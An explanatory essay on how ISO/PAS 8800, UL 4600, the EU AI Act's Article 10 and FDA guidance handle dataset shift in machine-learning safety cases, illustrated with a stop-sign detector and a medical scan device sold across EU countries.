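ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a stop-sign detector that misses signs on rainy nights. It applies where safety depends on a vehicle using sensors and algorithms to understand its surroundings.

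Most dataset shift falls under ISO 21448, because nothing in the component has broken. The randomly failing camera in the earlier example falls under both standards, because the camera's failure is a malfunction and the component's output of "no stop sign" for every grey picture is an insufficiency.

ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to these other standards. In the AMLAS example, engineers derived the permitted miss rate from the number of stop signs they expected per 1,000 miles. A manufacturer that derives this rate in its vehicle-level analysis will record the premise about class shares in one document and the test data in another. The developers who maintain the dataset may then never check for label shift, such as a change in how often signs appear.

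### Data, argument and operation in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO charges for the full text. Its free preview includes the introduction and headings but not the wording of the clauses, so the last column of this table describes how each clause's subject relates to the stationarity premise, not what the clause requires.

| Clause | Subject | Bearing on the stationarity premise |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5–8.7 | Structure and evaluation of the assurance argument, and the role of quantitative targets | Where an author would state the premise and its tolerance |
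| 9.5.3 | Refining the definition of the input space | Which inputs the claim covers |
| 11.4.3–11.4.4 | Dataset safety analysis and dataset requirements | Gaps between the data and the input space |
| 11.4.8–11.4.9 | Dataset validation and maintenance | Whether the data suit their purpose, and still do later |
| 12.5.6 | Evaluation of safety-related performance | The measured failure rate |
| 14.5 | Continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument | Whether the premise still holds |
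| 14.7–14.8 | Field data, risk evaluation, countermeasures and retraining | Evidence from use, and the response to it |

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), by engineers who worked from the full text of ISO/PAS 8800, lists nine properties that a dataset should have under the specification: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Developers use these properties, together with the safety requirements and the operational design domain (ODD), to write requirements for the data.

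Completeness means that a dataset covers the defined input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a dataset without night images for a vehicle meant to drive at night. Importance weighting is impossible when the training data don't overlap with operating conditions in this way, so checking completeness could prevent a serious error.

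But a dataset can cover every condition in the wrong proportions, as in the wet, dark season of the earlier example. Abbaspour and colleagues equate the input space with the ODD, which leaves out frequencies. Representativeness is the property most likely to deal with proportions, but the word could mean either that the data must match the frequencies in use or only that it must include every condition.

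Independence is about leakage between datasets. Developers violate it if they put successive frames of one video into both the training and test sets, or if both sets come from the same streets in the same weather. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on mapping datasets whose training and test sets covered some of the same places. Performance dropped significantly once the researchers removed the overlap. An independent test set gives a fairer estimate of performance on unseen streets, but only on streets like those in the test set.

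According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also emphasizes a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and its dataset requirements. If a manufacturer learns from vehicles in use that the component no longer meets a safety requirement, its engineers can trace which data supported the original claim. Engineers who discover that some labels follow an old rule can also find the safety requirements affected.

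The headings of ISO's August 2024 draft give more detail on two annexes. One, on development measures, has separate entries for out-of-distribution data (G.3.2) and distributional shift (G.3.3). The other contains an example assurance argument with "assurance claim points", which Burton and Herd use to attach a separate confidence argument to a point in the main one. One of these points supports an assumption (B.3.2), which is more than GSN requires. But both annexes are informative, so a manufacturer can conform without following them.

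Clause 14 is the most relevant to changes after the test. Its headings suggest that it requires re-evaluating the safety argument as well as the component's performance. Re-evaluating the argument is right, because a change in the roads can invalidate it even when the component has not changed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* adds that the manufacturer needs defined processes for this re-evaluation, which start from the measures in the original argument and may introduce more.

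For monitoring, Abbaspour and colleagues combine immediate signals, such as distances between features and changes in confidence, with later checks on labelled data. This is sensible because the immediate signals cannot detect pure concept shift. Abbaspour and colleagues also want the later results broken down by scenario type, which would help reveal a rise in the miss rate for half-hidden signs that an overall average might conceal.

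### Prompts in UL 4600

UL 4600 sets out how to assess a safety case, but not how to design the vehicle. Each clause states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements" that the safety case should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists five grades of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. Anyone who registers can read the standard online for free, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*.

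The standard's published scope includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, and lists training data, test data, other validation data and field reports. Field reports matter because evidence collected to check one premise depends on premises of its own. For example, if cars upload only the pictures that their software flags as unusual, the uploads will contain too few of the mistakes the component makes with high confidence.

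The scope also includes changes during a vehicle's life, such as environmental changes that affect the ODD and changes in object types and behaviour. Authors must consider these topics and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. They may exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk.

UL illustrates this with snow. The manufacturer excludes snow from the ODD, but snow can still fall unexpectedly during a journey. The manufacturer argues in the safety case that the vehicle can then stop in its lane. It also argues, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in the area to make the extra risk from these stops acceptable.

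This is an explicit premise about frequency, supported by evidence. To be as complete as the stop-sign argument, it also needs a number, such as at most two unexpected snowfalls a year, and a date by which to check it again. If the manufacturer moves the vehicles to a colder city, they can still stop as well as before, but the argument no longer holds.

UL 4600's sections 8.3 to 8.5 cover sensing, perception and machine learning. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a voting draft of these sections, so the current wording may differ. In that draft, a claim that perception performs acceptably (8.4.1) needs at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate, but the draft does not prescribe how to test for them.

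Both rates stay the same under pure label shift, if the false positive rate means the share of non-cases wrongly flagged. An author who reports them still has to say which mix of weather, light and roads they apply to.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a metric with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. UL 4600 treats a breach of the threshold as a violation of the claim. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, and leading indicators count events that may precede harm, such as near misses or unexpected activations of a fail-safe.

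Ratiu and colleagues identify the provisions that mention indicators. The most relevant ones are:

| Provision | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 5.4.3.2 | Indicators that help keep evidence valid for aspects of the vehicle that are hard to reproduce |
| 6.5.1.3 | Leading metrics to estimate the remaining risk, corrected against later results (highly recommended) |
| 14.6.2.2 | Considering whether a software update also requires new indicators |
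| 16.1.1 | Indicators in the safety case |
| 16.2.1–16.2.5 | Definitions of the indicators, which may not all be lagging |
| 16.3.1–16.3.2 | Collecting violations and other field data, and using them to improve the vehicle |
| 16.3.3 | Using other data to improve the indicators' predictions |

One objection to relying on lagging indicators is ethical. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that no developer should deploy a car it suspects is unsafe and then wait for several fatal crashes before correcting it. Another objection is statistical, and the stop-sign argument can illustrate it.

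Its top goal, G1, allows an average of 2 missed stop signs per 1,000 hours of driving. Suppose the manufacturer's cars drive 10,000 hours a week. The goal then allows an average of 20 misses a week. After each drive, engineers compare the component's outputs with a map of stop signs to count the signs it missed. They set the threshold at 31 misses in a week. If the true average is exactly 20 and the misses are independent, the count reaches the threshold by chance about once in 74 weeks.

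1. In May the hedges grow, and leaves hide parts of many signs. The component now misses 5 signs per 1,000 hours, or 50 a week on average.
2. The weekly count has a more than 99% chance of reaching the threshold.
3. The engineers check the indicators for the lower goals. The mix of weather and light (G3), the number of signs per hour (G4) and the share of signs outside the tested scope or rules (G5) are all within tolerance.
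4. That leaves the test result itself (G2) and assumption A1, that the miss rate within each combination of weather and light is no higher in use than in the test.
5. The engineers look at recordings of the missed signs. Most of the signs are half hidden by leaves, which few signs were in the test pictures. Assumption A1 is false.

Counting crashes would have revealed the change far more slowly. If one missed sign in 1,000 leads to a crash, the change raises the crash rate from one every 50 weeks to one every 20. The hedges would have lost their leaves long before the manufacturer had the years of data needed to tell those rates apart.

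The engineers can use the threshold to detect the false premise only because they can compare the component's outputs with an independent record. They can see from the count that something in the argument is wrong, and use the lower indicators to narrow down the cause. They should also add an indicator for the share of half-hidden signs, so that next spring they get a warning before the miss rate rises.

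Ratiu and colleagues propose a formal version of this last step, using "meta-indicators" that monitor the other indicators. One raises an alarm when a high-level claim fails even though every indicator below it is within its threshold, as happened here. Another raises an alarm when a response to a violation does not prevent further violations.

They also warn that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within its threshold. Concept shift can easily cause this. If a new law makes an existing sign count as a stop sign, but nobody adds those signs to the map, the component will miss all of them and the weekly count will not change. Each indicator therefore needs a separate check that its reference labels follow the current rules.

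A count above the threshold is strong evidence against the claim but not proof, because chance can produce it. Misses can also cluster. One overgrown sign on a busy route could cause twenty misses in a week, so false alarms would occur more often than once in 74 weeks. A removed sign that the map still shows would also add false misses to the count.

### Coverage of the three types of shift

Neither the headings of ISO/PAS 8800 nor the published scope of UL 4600 mentions covariate, label or concept shift by name. The table compares what each document covers under other names.

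| Premise | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs stays the same (fails under covariate shift) | To state: dataset requirements on completeness and representativeness. To monitor: field data under clause 14 | To state: an argument about biased data, changes to the ODD and excluded conditions. To monitor: whatever the chosen indicators measure |
| Class shares stay the same (fails under label shift) | Not named. Representativeness could include them, and the vehicle-level analysis may rely on them | Not named. An author could treat them like the frequency of snow |
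| The correct output for an input stays the same (fails under concept shift) | Not named. Accurate labels do not ensure that the rules will stay the same, but re-evaluation under 14.5 could reveal a change | Partly covered by changes in behaviour. Indicators detect it only if they use current labels |

UL 4600's "changes in behaviour" can mean different types of shift for different components. Suppose a component predicts from a picture whether a pedestrian will step into the road. If pedestrians become bolder around driverless cars, the correct prediction for the same picture can change, which is concept shift. For a component that only locates pedestrians, the same change in behaviour puts more people close to the car, which is covariate shift. "Changes in object types" mostly means new classes, such as a new kind of scooter. The test provides no failure rate for these classes.

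Both documents therefore focus most on premises about inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 gives more detail on how to build and maintain a dataset, while UL 4600 is clearer about how to connect evidence from the road to a particular claim. A manufacturer could use ISO/PAS 8800 to write the dataset requirements and attach UL 4600's indicators to them. UL 4600 allows authors to draw on other standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

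The author has to supply more for class shares and labelling rules. The stop-sign argument's monitors for these premises would fit under either document's monitoring requirements, but an author who used only the published headings and scope as a checklist might not think of them.

### Duties without thresholds

Several engineers find the standards too general to apply without further work. Abbaspour and colleagues say existing standards give only high-level guidance, and they try to turn ISO's dataset properties into measurable requirements. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses a separate scoring method to assure its datasets and describes this method as an evolution beyond ISO's list of properties. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) addresses how to measure representativeness.

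*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by its own safety case. The safety case's author must provide a suitable argument for that definition, and the standard's long lists of prompts make it harder to overlook something. But two manufacturers could meet the standard with very different limits on missed stop signs.

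Both standards deliberately leave much unspecified. ISO/PAS 8800's introduction says that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass or fail criteria for safety, and it does not prescribe a technology. It leaves the question of what risk society should accept outside its scope. It also says that any reasonable method of listing hazards can be acceptable, because the standard assesses the resulting safety case. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that nobody can design a vehicle from UL 4600, but that it forces developers to put together a structured argument.

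These are good reasons not to fix one tolerance for every system. How much change a component can tolerate depends on how far its tested bound lies below its target, so a single limit would be too lenient for some components and needlessly strict for others.

These reasons do not justify letting authors omit the tolerance altogether. A standard could require every failure rate to come with the conditions it describes, the largest departure from those conditions that the argument allows, and an indicator for that departure, without prescribing any of the numbers. Clause 9.5.5 of ISO/PAS 8800, on metrics and the design of thresholds, may already cover part of this. UL 4600 comes close, because each of its indicators needs a threshold, but the author chooses which claims get one. Ratiu and colleagues note that a safety case is too large to have an indicator for every claim. The claims without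 one will probably include premises that nobody thought to write down, so the example safety case that UL's committee is considering would be more useful if it included at least one such premise.

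## What the law requires of training and test data

Article 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes compulsory some properties of data that the vehicle standards leave to whoever writes the safety case. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, and requires both training and test data to be "sufficiently representative". It sets no limit on how large a mismatch can be and doesn't refer to distributions.

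### Article 10, phrase by phrase

The table uses the current wording from the European Commission's *Article 10*. The last column is an interpretation, because the Act does not use these terms.

| Phrase | Qualifier | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", 10(2)(d) | Practices "appropriate for the intended purpose" | Potentially all four, but most directly what y means, and so P(y∣x) |
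| "Relevant", 10(3) | "In view of the intended purpose" | Which inputs and labels belong in the data, but not their shares |
| "Representative", 10(3) | "Sufficiently" | P(x) and P(y), and on a strict reading P(x∣y) and P(y∣x) too |
| "Free of errors", 10(3) | "To the best extent possible" | P(y∣x) within the data set |
| "Complete", 10(3) | "To the best extent possible" | Whether every kind of input occurs, but not how often |
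| "Appropriate statistical properties", 10(3) | For groups of persons, "where applicable" | P(x) across groups, and possibly P(y) and P(x∣y) within them |
| The "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting", 10(4) | "To the extent required by the intended purpose" | Any of the four, depending on how the setting differs |

The Commission's own summary of the article leaves out the qualifiers "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". It also describes data that must "reflect" the setting, while the article requires only that they "take into account" its characteristics. The summary is not binding, and a provider who followed it would be aiming at a stricter rule than the law contains.

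A sensible reading is that data are sufficiently representative for a particular figure if they match the part of the distribution on which that figure depends. For sensitivity, this is P(x|y) among the true cases, so a test set with equal class shares can measure it well. A stricter reading would require a random sample of the people the system will be used on, which would match all four distributions. This reading is less sensible because it would rule out the test set with equal class shares.

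The law covers labels less clearly. Recital 67, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, says that the data sets "including the labels" should be relevant and sufficiently representative. This could mean that the labels must follow the rules in force where the system operates, which would cover P(y|x), or it could mean only that every class must appear. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create a duty.

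Article 10(3) also lets providers meet these requirements with a combination of data sets. Taken literally, this could allow a component trained on pictures from the whole year but tested only on pictures from summer, because the two data sets together represent the year.

Article 10(2)(d) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a written stationarity premise, since it requires providers to formulate their assumptions. It does not require them to specify how much shift is tolerable or when the assumptions expire, and neither Article 10(3) nor Article 10(4) mentions time.

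### A device certified in one country and sold in another

Suppose a manufacturer tests a device on scans from German hospitals, has it certified in Germany and then sells it in Portugal. In this invented example, the device has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 10% of the German patients have the disease. A certificate from one member state allows the manufacturer to sell the device throughout the EU, so no Portuguese authority has to re-examine the test data before the device goes on sale.

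| Difference in Portugal | What changes | Effect | Closest phrase in Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of sick patients are over 70, compared with 30% in the test | P(x) | The miss rate rises from 10% to 11.5%, if it is 7% for younger patients and 17% for older ones | "Groups of persons" |
| Only 2% of patients have the disease | P(y) | Sensitivity stays the same, but the positive predictive value falls from 67% to 27% | "Sufficiently representative" |
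| Older scanners show the disease less clearly | P(x∣y) | The German sensitivity no longer applies | "Functional setting" |
| Portuguese doctors count milder findings as disease | P(y∣x) | The device misses many patients whom it was right not to flag in Germany | Assumptions, 10(2)(d) |

Article 10(4) covers every row, because each difference belongs to the geographical setting. But it specifies only the cause, so the provider has to work out which distributions have changed. The remedy depends on which ones did. The manufacturer can correct the predictive value with a calculation once it knows the Portuguese prevalence. To account for the older scanners, it needs new scans. New scans alone would not account for the different diagnostic rule, because if German doctors labelled 10,000 Portuguese scans, the labels would still be wrong for Portugal.

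Article 42 presumes that a system complies with Article 10(4) if its developers trained and tested it on data that reflect the specific setting in which it is intended to be used. The German data would support this presumption in Germany but hardly in Portugal. The manufacturer could still argue that the differences do not matter for this device, or restrict the intended purpose to German hospitals.

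### Accuracy, instructions and monitoring

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. But a declared predictive value is of little use to a Portuguese hospital unless the instructions also give the prevalence.

Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. A buyer is most likely to find a premise about distributions in this description, such as a list of tested scanners or the definition of disease used to assign the labels. Under Article 26, a hospital that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, which gives it some responsibility for P(x).

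Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act's requirements. Those requirements include Article 10, so a provider has to ask whether old test data are still representative. But Article 72 does not require fresh labels or set a deadline for noticing a change. A provider who monitored only the inputs could not detect pure concept shift, and it is unclear whether such monitoring would satisfy the law.

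The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, removed the Commission's power to impose a template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Recommending in that guidance that providers label a random sample of the data their systems receive in use would fill much of the gap.

### Application dates and exemptions

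The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10:

- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring.
- 2 August 2028 for products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The monitoring duty in Article 72 of the Act has not been postponed, but the rules that make a system high-risk have been, so the duty presumably has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

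Many devices will remain exempt for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model in the EU before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) Dataset shift does not count as a change in design. A device first sold in Germany in 2027 could therefore enter the Portuguese market in 2031 without its manufacturer having to show under Article 10 that the German data are suitable. The EU's medical device law would still apply, with its own rules on clinical evidence and surveillance.

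The Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where the law for a product already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Medical device law is eligible, so Article 10 may end up applying to devices only in part.

Cars are in a separate group of products. Under the Omnibus, only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to this group, and Article 10 is not one of them. The stop-sign component will have to meet comparable data requirements only when they are added to EU vehicle law, which according to the Omnibus should happen "in due course". Machinery has now moved into the same group.

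### The missing standard on datasets

European standards are supposed to turn phrases like "sufficiently representative" into criteria engineers can check. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption starts only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

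The standard for Article 10 will be EN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the standard's scope includes metrics and a methodology for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. In February 2026 the drafters aimed to send the draft to the Commission by 15 June, before opening it to public comment. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed EN 18284 and the standard on bias as under development in July.

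An outline from June 2025 suggests that the standard will cover more than the inputs. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), who leads the working group, lists chapters on annotations, on maintaining and retiring datasets, and on the "semantic independence" of test data. The chapter on annotations could cover P(y|x), and the one on maintenance could deal with outdated data. Davenport says the group left out a provision on using sensitive personal data to check for bias partly because nobody knew how to standardise terms like "strictly necessary". "Sufficiently" is just as vague, but the group can't leave it out because it is part of a requirement.

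The drafters are also short of time. Late standards were one reason for postponing the Act's requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a shortened procedure in which a draft that passes the public enquiry skips the final vote. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. If a reviewer objected that the draft measured representativeness without naming a population, the published standard could still contain the flaw. According to the law firm CMS, critics say that the smaller drafting group and compressed steps weaken the principle of consensus. But a draft can still fail the public enquiry. ETUC reports that the draft standard on quality management failed to win enough votes in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. It had been published by July.

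### Medical devices in the United States

US regulators name the reference population more directly. In October 2021 the Food and Drug Administration, with its Canadian and British counterparts, published ten guiding principles called *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. One is that study participants and data sets should represent the intended patient population. The explanation lists age, sex, race and ethnicity as well as how the device receives its measurements, so the principle covers scanners as well as patients. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, adopted its own version in January 2025. Both versions also call on manufacturers to monitor models in use.

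Under a 2022 statute, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its FDA application. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan should describe the planned modifications, set out the protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application.

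For example, the manufacturer of the scan device could plan to extend it to another company's scanner, and specify in advance how many labelled scans it will collect and what sensitivity the device must reach on them. This works well for changes the manufacturer can foresee. The plan can't cover an unexpected new definition of the disease, and having a plan does not reveal whether a shift has occurred.

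The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on the lifecycle of AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe how they will monitor performance after sale. In September 2025 the agency requested public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift, but the request imposes no duties. The FDA's binding quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require manufacturers to gather feedback after sale. These rules apply to devices in general and do not require manufacturers to check whether the test data still match the patients.

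| Text | Does it bind? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10, 13, 15, 26 and 72 | Yes, for high-risk systems that are not exempt, once the dates above arrive |
| Recital 67 | No, but courts can use it to interpret Article 10 |
| Harmonised standards | No, but following one gives a presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited it |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans | No |
| US statute on change control plans | Yes, for manufacturers that want to use such a plan |
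| FDA guidance | No, but the FDA decides whether the device may be sold |
| Guiding principles from the FDA and the international forum | No |

### Representative of whom?

Sources disagree on whether "representative" can be tested without a named population. Mukundan and colleagues argue that inspecting a dataset, enlarging it or balancing its demographics cannot establish representativeness on its own. They say an institution has to justify the population it uses for comparison and show how patients, disease prevalence, sampling and measurement differ between the test and the place of use. By contrast, the scope of the draft dataset standard treats representativeness as a quality of the dataset, to be assessed with metrics like completeness or correctness.

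The age difference between German and Portuguese patients supports Mukundan and colleagues' argument. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 sick patients in a test set are over 70. That matches the German patient population, in which 30% are over 70. In the Portuguese population the figure is 45%, so the test set has 150 too few patients over 70, a shortfall more than nine times the typical variation from random sampling. Because the dataset is the same, no metric calculated from it alone could give both results. The drafters can avoid this problem by making the reference population an input to their metrics.

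The Act identifies the population only as precisely as the provider describes the intended use. The data must be representative "in view of the intended purpose", which the Act defines to include the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states. A provider that states only "adults with suspected pneumonia", without specifying a country, type of hospital or scanner, can claim that almost any large collection of scans is representative. The Act would be easier to enforce if standards or guidance required the intended purpose to list the populations against which the provider has compared its data.

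Naming the population is necessary, but it doesn't show that the data represent that population. The committee that drafts the European AI standards surveyed its 195 eligible participants, and 146 replied. ETUC cautions that even these results may not be fully representative, since the 49 who did not reply may differ from those who did. Patients are harder to compare, because two groups can match in age and sex and still differ in something nobody recorded. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about individuals.

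"Sufficiently" also has to be defined by a number, here the highest permitted miss rate. Once the provider has named the population, it can use the bound from the stop-sign argument. Older patients are 1.5 times as common among the sick in Portugal as in the test, so the miss rate there is at most 1.5 × 10% = 15%, provided the device performs as it did in the test within each age group. If the permitted miss rate is 15%, the German data are sufficiently representative as regards age. If it is 12%, the bound is too loose to support that claim, but the separate results for each age group still do, because they give a miss rate of 11.5%. If it is 11%, the device exceeds the limit however representative the data are.

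Mukundan and colleagues would put such reasoning in a "Validity Case", a document that links each claim about a system to its evidence, its assumptions and the uses they support. The provider would supply evidence of what the system can do, and the institution using the system would justify applying that evidence in its own setting. If a material assumption failed, the institution would have to suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. Mukundan and colleagues write mainly about services such as hiring and healthcare, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their proposal works.

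Justifying a device locally would also be a heavy burden for small hospitals, which may have neither the statisticians nor enough confirmed cases to do it. Article 10 places the duty on the provider, which can compare data from many hospitals but may know little about any one of them. A workable division would have the provider publish its reference population and results by subgroup, and the hospital check its own patients, scanners and diagnostic rules against them.
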